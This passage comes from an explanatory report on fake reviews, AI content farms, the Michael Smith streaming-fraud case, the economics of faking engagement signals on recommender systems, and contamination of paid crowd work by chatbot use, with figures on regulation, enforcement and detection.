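| Reviews by staff | Bans them unless they disclose the connection | May be unlawful if a business asks for them |
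| Negative reviews | Bans groundless legal threats, and withholding low ratings while claiming to show every review | Bans hiding them |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | 10% of global turnover |

The US and UK laws both treat a review as fake if it doesn't reflect the reviewer's real experience, so a customer who has a chatbot tidy up her notes isn't breaking either law. A seller who refunds purchases in return for five-star reviews probably breaks both. The American ban on paid reviews doesn't cover a free sample given for an honest opinion, because the payment doesn't depend on what the reviewer thinks, but UK law requires the review to disclose the sample.

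The American rule counts star ratings without text as reviews, and it also bans buying or selling bot-generated followers and views. According to FTC guidance, competitors and customers can't sue under the rule, so enforcement depends on public authorities.

UK law puts more of the burden on businesses that publish reviews. They must take steps to prevent fake reviews. According to *Fake reviews* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cripps, they could be liable even for fakes they didn't know about.

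In principle, penalties could raise the cost of a fake review by far more than language models lowered it. If a fake review earns a seller $20, a 1 in 2,650 chance of the maximum American penalty would cancel the expected gain. This assumes that a court would treat every review as a separate violation and impose the maximum for each, and that the authorities could find the seller and collect the money.

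### Enforcement up to late 2026

American enforcement began slowly. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FTC had alleged a violation in only one case by December 2025, over a year after the rule took effect. That case, against Growth Cave, was mainly about false earnings claims. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gave recipients five business days to explain how they would comply.

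At about the same time, the FTC found that an AI company it had earlier settled with wasn't responsible for fake reviews. This suggests the FTC will pursue businesses that use fake reviews before it pursues companies whose models can write them.

The case against Premium Home Service came in May 2026. The FTC also accuses the company of creating thousands of listings for fake local repair companies. The complaint seeks civil penalties under the reviews rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. Illinois joined the complaint, and Minnesota filed a similar one. In October, Newsroom America reported that a federal court had halted the operations of Digital Forensics Corporation after the FTC accused it of making false promises to victims of sextortion and of using deceptive reviews.

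The largest sum came on 24 November, when the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million. The FTC had accused it of misleading customers about its reviews, its shipping times and the origin of its cotton (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The settlement bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein admitted no liability, and the payment covers all the allegations, so it gives little idea of what review manipulation alone would cost a company.

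The CMA started with advice. It examined more than 100 review publishers and wrote to 54 firms, and it says 90% made changes. Amazon and Google had also promised to improve their systems, but TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* explains that those agreements came under older law.

In March 2026 the CMA opened its first five formal review cases under the new Act. It is investigating whether

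- Autotrader and Feefo, which moderates Autotrader's reviews, left out some one-star reviews
- the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews
- Just Eat's rating system inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers
- Pasta Evangelists offered customers discounts for five-star reviews without disclosing it.

Feefo and Autotrader count as separate cases. None of these allegations involves machine-written text, and two of the practices, leaving out bad reviews and inflating scores, don't require anyone to write a fake review. A regulator can find such practices by examining a company's records, but may struggle even to identify someone who posts machine-written reviews from bought accounts.

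The CMA had planned to report on the five cases in September. On 14 October Cochrane (2026), who runs the CMA's consumer protection work, wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* that they were still open and promised an update in the coming months. Cochrane also reported seven settlements and more than £11.8 million in fines since April, but the settled cases were all about pricing.

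## Content farms and the audiences they fake

A content farm mass-produces cheap articles, pictures or songs and makes money from the views themselves, whereas a seller who buys fake reviews still has to sell a product. The farm's operator publishes through many websites, pages or artist names, which limits the damage if a platform bans one of them. An advertising company or a platform pays a small amount for each view or play, so the operator profits as long as the average item earns more than it costs.

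Suppose a website earns $5 in advertising for every 1,000 views and pays a writer $10 per article. Each article needs 2,000 views to break even. At the 2023 price of the most expensive model in Musser's comparison, a 600-word article cost about 5 cents, so it needs only ten. If articles average 50 views, each earns 25 cents. The owner loses $9.75 on each one the writer produces but makes 20 cents on each one from the model, and so has a reason to publish thousands of model-written articles. The advertising rate and the writer's fee are invented, but at any realistic values a model makes it profitable to publish articles that almost nobody reads.

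If people read a content farm's articles, their views are induced engagement, and checking for bots won't catch the farm. Discouraging it then requires recommenders to stop promoting it or advertisers to stop paying it. If the farm uses bots as its audience, the views are faked signals, and the payer can refuse to count them whether a person or a model made the content.

### News sites without editors

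NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has counted AI-written content farms since spring 2023. Its first count found 49 sites in seven languages, some publishing hundreds of articles a day, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* explains that NewsGuard's analysts searched for phrases chatbots often produce, then used software to check that each site was mostly machine-written. Like the search that uncovered the fox8 botnet, this method mainly finds operators who don't read what they publish.

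NewsGuard's count of AI-generated news sites reached 125 within weeks, according to MediaPost's *AI-Generated News Sites More Than Double*, probably in part because NewsGuard was looking harder. The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* later put the count at 966. NewsGuard's running tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, put it at 3,006 by 17 March 2026.

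NewsGuard includes a site only if AI produces a substantial part of its content with little human oversight, readers could mistake that content for journalists' work, and the site doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI. These criteria exclude a newspaper whose editors check AI-written drafts.

The latest figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. In March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) launched a system that combines its analysts' work with an automated detector from Pangram, the company behind the browser data on LinkedIn and X. The Decoder reported that month that the count had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. But doubling to about 3,000 in a year means adding an average of only 125 a month. Either new farms had recently started appearing much faster, or the detector was finding sites that already existed. NewsGuard also sells its data to advertisers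 and platforms, so it benefits from a high count.

A count of sites doesn't measure how many people read them. Three thousand sites that each publish two dozen articles a day would produce about 72,000 in total, but most might have hardly any readers.

Many of these sites earn their money from programmatic advertising, in which software places adverts without regard to the quality of the site. Well-known brands therefore fund content farms without knowing it. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that unless brands exclude untrustworthy sites, their adverts will keep appearing on them. Excluding a farm would cut off its income even if all its readers were real.

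### AI images on Facebook

Other farms find their audience through a social network's recommender. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) found that Facebook's feed sometimes recommended unlabelled AI images to users who didn't follow the pages that posted them and didn't realise the images were AI-generated. The pages' operators seemed to want profit or popularity rather than political influence.

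*Spam*, by DiResta, Reddy and Goldstein, describes spammers who made money by posting AI-generated pictures of animals and sending users to websites full of adverts. Scammers used pages stolen from small businesses to advertise products that didn't seem to exist. Other page owners were harmless and just wanted more followers for their pictures of babies, kitchens or birthday cakes.

These operators can generate new pictures with an image model, so they don't need to copy other people's posts as the page administrators in Kosovo and Macedonia did. A filter that looks for copies can't match the new pictures.

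The resulting likes are real, although some come from people who mistakenly believe the images show real things. Someone who admires a photograph of a hand-built kitchen may feel differently once she learns that nobody built it, but Facebook records the same like either way. DiResta and Goldstein showed that the feed recommended such images to strangers, but not what share of anyone's feed they made up.

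Content farms can do the same with video. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a TikTok account in Indonesia that posts hoax videos about Apple products to attract engagement. One showed a magnetic charging port that Apple had never announced for the iPhone 18. Two detectors gave probabilities of 100% and 76.4% that the video was AI-generated.

### Michael Smith's listeners

The best-documented case of a content farm that also faked its audience is in music streaming. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes a scheme that ran from about 2017 to 2024. Smith, a North Carolina musician, put songs he owned on services such as Spotify and Apple Music, used software to play them continuously from bot accounts, and collected the royalties.

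Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide royalties pro rata, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. An artist with a certain percentage of all plays gets about that percentage of the money:

artist's payment = royalty pool × (artist's plays ÷ all plays)

Suppose a music service divides $1 million among musicians in proportion to their plays, and there are 300 million genuine plays. If someone adds 3 million fake plays of his own tracks, he gets about $9,900, and the other musicians together get that much less. The service still pays out $1 million, so it has less reason to look for the fakes than if it had to cover the loss itself.

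In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a breakdown of the business. He had 1,040 bot accounts, and each could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays. At half a cent a play, that would bring in $3,307.20 a day, or $1.2 million a year. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that the bots produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, which is about four times the 2017 rate.

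Smith's later figures give a rough idea of the profit. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play. According to the indictment, he spent $1.3 million between about 2020 and 2023, mainly on the bot accounts. An AI music company supplied the songs for 15% of their revenue, with a minimum of $2,000 a month. If it received 15% of the whole $12 million, the songs cost $1.8 million, and that would put the cost of accounts and songs together at about 0.08 cents a play, roughly a quarter of what a play earned. The rest had to cover computers, the people who registered the accounts, and his partners' shares.

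### Why he needed so many songs

Smith had the bots before he had enough music. He tried using a publicist's catalogue and then selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2019 he explained the problem to a partner: "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down."

If all 661,440 daily plays had gone to one song, it would have had about 20 million plays a month, which would have looked suspicious for a song nobody had heard of. Spread across 10,000 songs, the same plays come to 66 a day each. Across 200,000 songs, they come to about three a day, which is unremarkable for an unknown musician. A service that looked only at plays per song couldn't remove Smith's songs without also removing many genuine ones.

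In the indictment's example, a billion plays are spread over tens of thousands of songs, so that each song is played only a couple of times. The arithmetic is wrong, since 50,000 songs would get 20,000 plays each, but 20,000 plays of a song still look far less suspicious than a billion.

Before generative AI, someone had to write and record each song. Under the 2019 agreement, the AI company supplied 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month. A song could cost as little as 20 cents at the minimum fee, and between $1.65 and $16.50 at the $110,000 a month Smith reported in June 2019. AI made the fraud larger by supplying songs, while fairly simple software played them. The Justice Department's description of the case as "super-intelligence assisted" is therefore misleading about the technology.

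Spreading the plays across many songs made each song look ordinary, but the accounts still looked unusual. Playing 636 songs a day, at a little over two minutes each, takes all 24 hours. The royalties also went to one owner. A service that examines accounts and payments together can find this pattern even when no single song looks suspicious.

In 2018 a distributor, a firm that delivers musicians' songs to streaming services, told Smith it had received several reports of abuse and planned to remove his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019. He denied everything and continued for years, so he benefited from weak enforcement as well as weak detection.

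The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) reports that Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and was sentenced in October to 18 months in prison. He also agreed to give up more than $8 million. Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years, but the music industry welcomed the result as a deterrent. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud* describes a Danish man who also got 18 months in 2024 for using bots to inflate plays of just 689 tracks. Streaming fraud doesn't require AI, but AI makes it easier to expand.

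### How much AI music people hear

Since January 2025 the French streaming service Deezer has used its own detector to count fully AI-generated tracks. The table combines its announcements with reports from Music In Africa (*AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*) and The Next Web (*Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI*, 2026). The most recent figures come from the Deezer press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

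| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads | AI tracks' share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Uploads of AI tracks grew ninefold in a year and a half, then seem to have levelled off. AI tracks make up a much smaller share of listening than of uploads. Deezer judged up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. If the 85% figure still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays.

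The same figures suggest that most streaming fraud involves music not made by AI. Fraudulent plays of AI tracks would make up about 0.9% to 2.6% of all plays, or between a tenth and a third of the 8% that Deezer judged fraudulent. Removing every AI track would therefore leave most of the fraud in place, unless the fraudsters depended on those tracks as Smith did.

Deezer makes these judgements itself and also licenses its AI detector to other companies. If some bots escape its checks, the true share of fraud is higher.

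Some AI music does reach people. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two figures describe different groups, and a single track in a large collection was enough to count. Still, many listeners evidently don't know what they have saved. In a blind test for the previous year's survey, 97% of people couldn't tell two AI songs from a real one. That share is oddly high, since people who guess will sometimes be right.

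### What the platforms changed

In 2025 Deezer began labelling AI music and excluding it from automatic recommendations and editors' playlists. It also withholds royalties for any play it judges fraudulent. In July 2026 it said it would delete AI tracks linked to fraud, along with tracks that nobody had played for six months. Deleting unplayed tracks mostly reduces clutter, because a track without plays earns nothing. Deezer also plans to let users hide AI music from their search results before the end of 2026.

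Other services have chosen different rules. The Next Web reports that Bandcamp has banned AI music and Tidal has cut royalties for it, while Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon mainly rely on labels and badges. Deezer isn't an isolated case, as Apple Music's executives say more than a third of the service's uploads are fully AI-generated.

These measures affect the two kinds of farm differently. A label or a ban on recommendations can reduce how many people hear an AI song, but it doesn't affect a bot, which plays whatever its operator chooses. Withholding royalties for fake plays removes the bot operator's income but doesn't affect a farm with real listeners. Tidal's lower royalties reduce the income of both kinds of farm, and of musicians who make AI songs people enjoy.

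No one has measured the effect of these rules separately from other changes. After Deezer stopped recommending AI tracks, uploads continued to rise, and AI tracks' reported share of plays rose from about 0.5% in November 2025 to between 1% and 3% in January 2026. That share might have risen further without the rule, and part of the increase could come from better detection. The fraudulent share of AI-track plays, which Deezer put at up to 70% in November and up to 85% in January, is a poor measure of success. If AI tracks get 100 genuine plays and 100 fake ones, half their plays are fraudulent. If a ban on recommendations then cuts the genuine plays to 20, the fraudulent share rises to 83% even though the number of fake plays stays the same. A larger share of AI music's listeners may therefore be genuine on services that still recommend it.

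Deezer's rules also apply only to Deezer. Smith's songs were on several services at once, and an operator who does the same today loses only the income Deezer would have paid him.

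## What a recommender learns from faked engagement

Unlike Michael Smith, most people who fake engagement earn nothing from the fakes themselves. They want a recommender to show their post or product to real people. How many people they reach on a given budget depends on how the recommender uses each signal.

### Weight divided by price

Suppose for now that the recommender's weighted sum uses the likes and comments a post has already received, instead of predictions about each viewer. If a signal has weight w and a surviving fake costs p, each dollar spent on fakes adds w/p to the score. A manipulator gets the most for his money from the signal with the highest w/p, so this ratio measures how fragile a signal is. Adding well-protected signals doesn't help much, because he can ignore them and keep buying the most fragile one.

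Old ranking weights from Facebook and Twitter show how much more a comment or reply could count than a like. In early 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around what it called meaningful social interactions. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents that a like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction for 5 and a "significant" comment for 30. Twitter published its weights in 2023. The revised version in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. The first version apparently valued replies twice as highly, since NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, put a reply at 27 retweets. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted for 75, according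 to Social Media Today.

Both sets are out of date. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists X's weights in August 2026 as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link.

The table shows how many points a dollar would buy under each set of weights. It uses the earlier prices of 0.43 cents for a like and 2.5 cents for a stock comment, and the calculated costs of an original comment, which are 59 cents from a paid writer and 3.6 cents from a model. These prices come from different platforms and years, so only the large differences are meaningful.

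| What the dollar buys | Facebook, 2018 | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 233 | 116 | 116 |
| Original comments from a paid writer | 51 | 23 | 8 |
| Original comments from a model | 833 | 375 | 139 |
| Stock comments | 1,200 | 540 | 200 |

If the platform filters out stock comments, a manipulator who has to pay writers gets more per dollar from likes under all three sets of weights. Even the 30 points Facebook gives a comment can't make up for its cost, which is about 137 times that of a like. If a model writes the comments, they become the better purchase under all three sets, and under Facebook's weights they add 3.6 times as many points per dollar as likes. A heavy weight on comments was reasonable while they took effort to write, but it makes them the best target for manipulation once a model can write them.

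To make every point cost a faker at least a given amount, a platform has to keep each signal's weight in proportion to the price of faking it. If the price of a fake original comment falls sixteenfold, its weight has to fall by the same factor. Facebook's 30 points for such a comment would become slightly less than 2, which is close to the weight of a like.

If the platform doesn't filter out stock comments, they are the best ones to buy, and language models add nothing. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook required only five different tokens for a comment to count as significant, so "such an important point about hiring" would have earned all 30 points. But Facebook told publishers in 2018 that it wouldn't count engagement bait, such as asking users to comment, as meaningful interaction, according to *Advice from Facebook for reaching wider audiences after the latest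 newsfeed updates*.

Facebook also multiplied the points by 0.3 when the two people were strangers and by 0.5 when they only shared a group. This made bought engagement less valuable, because bought accounts are usually strangers. It didn't change which signal gave buyers the most points for their money, since the multiplier applied equally to likes and comments.

### From counts to predictions

In practice the weights mostly apply to predictions, so a fake reply adds no points directly. It helps a post only if it leads the model to predict more replies from real viewers.

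JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code X released in August, explains that the formula multiplies each action's weight by the chance that a particular viewer will take that action. A popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes ignores these chances. It came from dividing the weight of a report (234, counted against the post) by the weight of a like (0.5), but the chance that a viewer will report a post is usually tiny. Large weights partly reflect how rare the actions are. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.5% chance of replying, a like weighted at 0.5 and a reply weighted at 5 contribute equally to the score.

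The fragility ratio therefore needs another term:

gain per dollar = w × s / p

Here s is how much one fake action raises the predicted chance of that action. If the model predicted each action from the share of past viewers who took it, s would be the same for a fake reply as for a fake like, and the order in the table would stand. If the model relied mainly on each viewer's own history, s would be small and most fake actions would be wasted.

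Outsiders can't measure s from published weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute explained that Twitter withheld its trained models in 2023 because releasing them would have exposed users' data. Twitter did reveal that it multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, but that doesn't show how much extra reach those subscribers got. A higher score changes who sees a post, those people's reactions change the next predictions, and the effect varies by post.

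X was the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), so outsiders mostly have to guess the current weights at Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn.

X also changes its formula often. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of a chatbot, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* in early December that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708. He also found labels for reply-bait posts and AI-written replies. According to X's description of the reply-bait label, predicted replies don't count towards a labelled post's ranking, which sets w to zero for those posts instead of lowering it for all posts. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was already active.

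### Direct promotion

Faked engagement can do harm by pushing a particular item in front of more people and by distorting the data the recommender uses to learn what people like.

A new post is the easiest to push, because the recommender has little data on it. X reserves some room for such posts. According to JOPR, it can lift one post from a small account to around fifteenth place in a viewer's feed if fewer than about 1,000 people have seen it. Mick says early likes help decide which new post gets that place. A few fake likes can matter there, but would make no difference to a post that already has thousands.

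Real people then add engagement of their own. Suppose forty fake comments bring the recruiter's post to 10,000 extra readers, and 1% of them comment. The post now has 100 genuine comments it wouldn't otherwise have had. If the platform deletes all forty fakes a week later, the genuine comments remain, and so does whatever the recommender learned from them. Bot comments can also draw replies directly, as the labelled bot's comments did on Weibo.

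A good post could keep its new audience on merit, and readers would then lose little. The harm falls mainly on writers whose posts would otherwise have had those 10,000 readings, and they have no way of knowing about it.

### Corrupted data about tastes

Recommenders often predict what a person will like from what people with similar histories liked. In a shilling attack, the attacker creates fake users that imitate the behavior of a chosen group and also like an item the attacker wants to promote. The recommender then predicts that real members of the group will like it too.

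Suppose 1,000 people listen to podcasts about hiring, and 20 of them also like a new podcast. A recommender that uses this share estimates that the next such listener has a 2% chance of liking it. Someone then adds 50 fake listeners who play the usual hiring podcasts and the new one. The share becomes 70 out of 1,050, or 6.7%, so the estimate has more than tripled even though fewer than 5% of the profiles are fake.

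Fakes distort the estimate far more when the group is small. If only 100 people listened to such podcasts and two liked the new one, the same 50 fakes would raise the estimate from 2% to 35%. In the larger group, even catching 40 of the 50 fakes would leave the estimate at 3%, one and a half times the true figure.

These fakes needn't contain any text, so they don't depend on language models. Language models help when the recommender also uses reviews or comments, or when the platform checks whether a profile looks like a person's. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to June 2026, describes several related attacks. Some attackers use bots to share and repost false news so that it looks popular. Others rewrite articles to change how a news recommender ranks them, or add invented user posts to the data that platforms and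 their detection systems learn from. In other research, bots learn by trial and error when to interact to gain influence without being caught.

Personalisation can also work against the faker. The accounts that sold engagement to the Riga researchers had promoted cryptocurrency scams, shops and politicians. If forty such cheap accounts comment on the recruiter's post, a recommender may show it to more people who click on cryptocurrency scams, which is the wrong audience. A convincing shilling profile needs a history that matches the target group, which takes more work or an older account.

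Corrupted data is harder to fix than a bad weight. A platform can change a weight in minutes, but a deleted account still affects a trained model until the platform retrains it. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that two recommenders with different algorithms and the same data generally behave more alike than two with the same algorithm and different data.

### How producers respond to cheaper gaming

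People who make content also adapt to whatever the recommender rewards. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a competition in which each producer decides how much to invest in quality (q) and how much in gaming tricks (g), such as a sensational headline. Their main example, with users' tolerance for tricks set to 1, is

engagement = q + g

user's benefit = a + q − g

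producer's cost = q + c × g

Here, a is what a user gets from a post with neither quality nor tricks, and c, which is below 1, is the cost of gaming relative to quality. The platform shows each user the post with the highest engagement, but only if the user's benefit is at least zero, because otherwise the user leaves.

A producer in this model uses as many tricks as users will tolerate, because tricks are a cheaper way to raise engagement than quality. Once the user's benefit has fallen to zero, the producer can add another trick only by also adding enough quality to keep the user from leaving. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, so the best articles tend to have clickbait headlines.

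The outcome is simple enough to calculate with two producers, identical users and a = 1. Being shown to a user is worth 1 to a producer.

| Cost of gaming relative to quality (c) | Average quality users see | Average benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that cheaper gaming raises average quality in this kind of case, yet users end up worse off. When tricks are free, producers spend all their money on quality, but each unit of quality only makes up for another trick. Random recommendations would give users a benefit of 1, because producers couldn't improve their chances of being shown and so wouldn't use tricks.

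Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing the platform's metric could improve quality by making gaming easier. In this example, that would not help users. The result also depends on producers being equally able and on users knowing in advance what a post is worth to them. The example leaves out the advantage a recommender would have over random choice if it had to separate good writers from bad ones.

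The evidence that gaming is correlated with quality is modest. Immorlica and colleagues used ratings from 1,730 Twitter users, and measured gaming by angry tone and quality by number of likes. The correlation was 0.13 in the algorithmic feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are an engagement signal, so angry posts could get more of them without being better.

Users have to put up with clickbait, unlike faked signals. Fake comments that readers hardly notice don't drive anyone away, so a producer who buys them doesn't need to add quality to compensate. The model covers this case if g stands for fakes and the user's benefit becomes a + q. If fakes cost more than quality, both producers invest only in quality, and users get an average benefit of 1.67. If fakes cost less, both buy only fakes, and the benefit drops to 1, the same as with random recommendations.

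In this version, nearly all the damage happens when faking becomes cheaper than doing good work. Further drops in the cost of faking don't hurt users. Real producers have different costs, so they would switch to faking at different times and the decline would be gradual. The decline could also be deeper, because a scam can be worse than nothing and its victims don't find out until later.

Facebook's 2018 change, which raised the weight of comments, is a rough real-world test. Only the ratio of weight to cost matters to a producer, so the change gave producers the same incentive as lowering the cost of attracting comments. Hagey and Horwitz reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that a divisive post about white people had drawn 16,000 comments while the company's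 other work struggled. In surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse.

Parties and publishers that had lost reach had a reason to blame Facebook, and no parties stayed on the old formula for comparison. But Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion, which didn't depend on any of the comments being fake.

### What makes a proxy harder to fake

A platform can try to protect itself by lowering the ratio w/p, either by raising the price of a fake or by reducing the weight that any fake can have. Both approaches place part of the burden on honest users.

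A cost protects a signal best if the faker has to pay it for every action. Twitter's subscription in 2023 charged a flat fee that raised the score of all a subscriber's posts, so someone who posted 300 times a month paid a three-hundredth of the fee for each. Requiring a purchase protects reviews better because the faker has to buy each new product, although a refund can cancel the cost. The burden falls on people who have little money or have an opinion about something they didn't buy.

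Another approach is to limit how much one person can count. By JOPR's reading, X gives the second post by the same author in a feed 62.5% of its score, the third about 44% and the fourth 34%. Four posts from one account then count as much as 2.4 posts from separate accounts. A faker can avoid the limit by using more accounts, so how well it deters faking depends on what another account costs. The limit also lowers the scores of posts by prolific writers whom readers like.

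Platforms can wait before they trust a signal, or check a sample. If a platform investigates one comment in twenty and deletes the account behind every fake it finds, each fake comment costs the faker, on average, 5% of the account's value. That is less than half a cent for the 8.6-cent Facebook account from Riga, and almost $8 for an established account at the median asking price of $157. Spot checks therefore deter people with valuable accounts but hardly affect anyone who uses disposable ones.

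Checking also takes time and produces mistakes. Xiong and colleagues point out that attackers can try many variations at little cost, while defenders have to pay for verification and lose users' trust with every false alarm. An honest newcomer whose comment waits a day for approval may miss the discussion.

What the check measures matters as much as how strict it is. According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the code X released in May 2026 counted video views only if the video was longer than a set minimum. That stops people from collecting video views by attaching a two-second clip to a text post, but it wouldn't stop a bot, which can play a long video as easily as a short one.

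A platform can also require several kinds of engagement, such as likes, original comments and shares between friends, before it promotes a post. A manipulator then has to pay for all of them, whereas he could raise a summed score by buying only the cheapest. But the platform would also fail to promote a useful reference table that hundreds of people save and nobody discusses.

The source of a signal can matter more than its type. Metz reports that Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people before the 2018 change and found that they cared more about whom they interacted with than about how. On original posts, X weights a reply at 20 instead of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other. To benefit, a faker first has to persuade the viewer to follow him, and he can't buy that follow from a bot seller. But newcomers get less reach because they have few connections.

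Protection can also hurt the platform by lowering engagement. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the boost for posts likely to attract comments and reshares further down a chain of sharing, but only for posts on civic and health topics. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. Mark Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change to other topics if it lowered engagement, according to documents Hagey and Horwitz saw.

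### Clicks from honest AI agents

A recommender can also learn the wrong thing when nobody is trying to deceive it. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to find her a kettle. The agent opens thirty product pages and buys one kettle. The purchase reflects what she wanted, but the other twenty-nine page views are almost no evidence of her tastes, because she never saw those pages.

Agents can produce most of the data before most people use them. If 80 shoppers open five pages each, 20 send agents that open thirty each, and every shopper buys one item, the agents account for 60% of the 1,000 page views but only 20% of the purchases. A recommender that learns from page views would mostly learn which listings agents open. Agents may favour pages with complete specifications and ignore the photographs that people care about.

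Agents' choices are also less independent than people's. If 200 shoppers use agents built on the same model, and that model tends to choose the first product that meets the requirements, the recommender counts one habit as 200 independent preferences. Human buyers follow fashions too, but hundreds of them rarely reason in the same way.

An agent can also affect its owner's recommendations. X uses a viewer's recent activity to find posts for her, as JOPR describes. If an agent uses her account to read posts about warehouse robots for a work project, her feed may fill up with similar posts.

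Blocking agents as bots would punish people who use them honestly. A better solution is for agents to identify themselves, so that the platform can leave their page views out of its training data and still count what the owner buys, keeps or returns. But an owner will let her agent identify itself only if the platform doesn't slow it down, turn it away or show it higher prices for doing so. Otherwise she has a reason to pass it off as herself, and the platform can no longer tell her agent from a bot used to inflate page views.

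## Paid annotators and survey respondents who use AI

A recommender mostly learns from things people do for their own reasons, such as buying a kettle, but survey researchers and AI developers often pay for opinions. A psychologist might pay a few hundred people to fill in a questionnaire, and an AI company might pay thousands of annotators to write example answers or pick the better of two. Payment attracts people who wouldn't otherwise take part, but some of them only want the money, and a chatbot can now do much of the work for them.

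### Why workers hand tasks to a model

Suppose a task pays $2 and takes 12 minutes, so a worker who does it herself earns $10 an hour. If she uses a chatbot and finishes in two minutes, she earns $60 an hour. The buyer receives a paragraph or a click and can't tell from it whether the worker or the chatbot made the decision.

Withholding payment barely changes this. If the buyer catches one AI-written task in twenty and refuses to pay for it, the worker still earns $57 an hour. If she values her time at $10 an hour, the chatbot saves her $1.67 worth of time per task. She is then better off working honestly only if getting caught costs her more than $31 on top of the lost payment, for example because she loses an account she needs for future work.

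Those numbers are invented, but real contractors work under similar pressure. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an investigation based on more than 50 interviews, describes conditions at Outlier, an AI training platform owned by the data company Scale AI, and at its competitors. Outlier's contractors work against a timer. If they run over, their pay rate drops, and on some projects they eventually get nothing for the task. One British contractor on $15 an hour did 12 hours of unpaid training alongside 36 hours of paid work, which cut his real rate to $11.25. Even contractors who want to do the work properly have a reason to use a chatbot if they would otherwise lose an hour's pay.

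The buyer can't tell AI-assisted feedback from faked feedback, since both may look like the same tidy paragraph. Most published estimates of contamination, meaning machine-made or manipulated entries in data taken to be human, count both.

### Summaries on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West produced one of the first estimates of AI use by paid online workers. They paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts, and estimated that a language model had written 33% to 46% of the summaries. With so few workers, chance alone could shift the estimate by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

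A larger study followed within weeks on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid participants for research. For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid 168 people £9 an hour to summarize a 400-word medical abstract. They trained a classifier on summaries people wrote before language models were in common use and on 1,440 summaries from OpenAI's models. Using the classifier, they estimated that about a third of the participants' summaries were machine-written.

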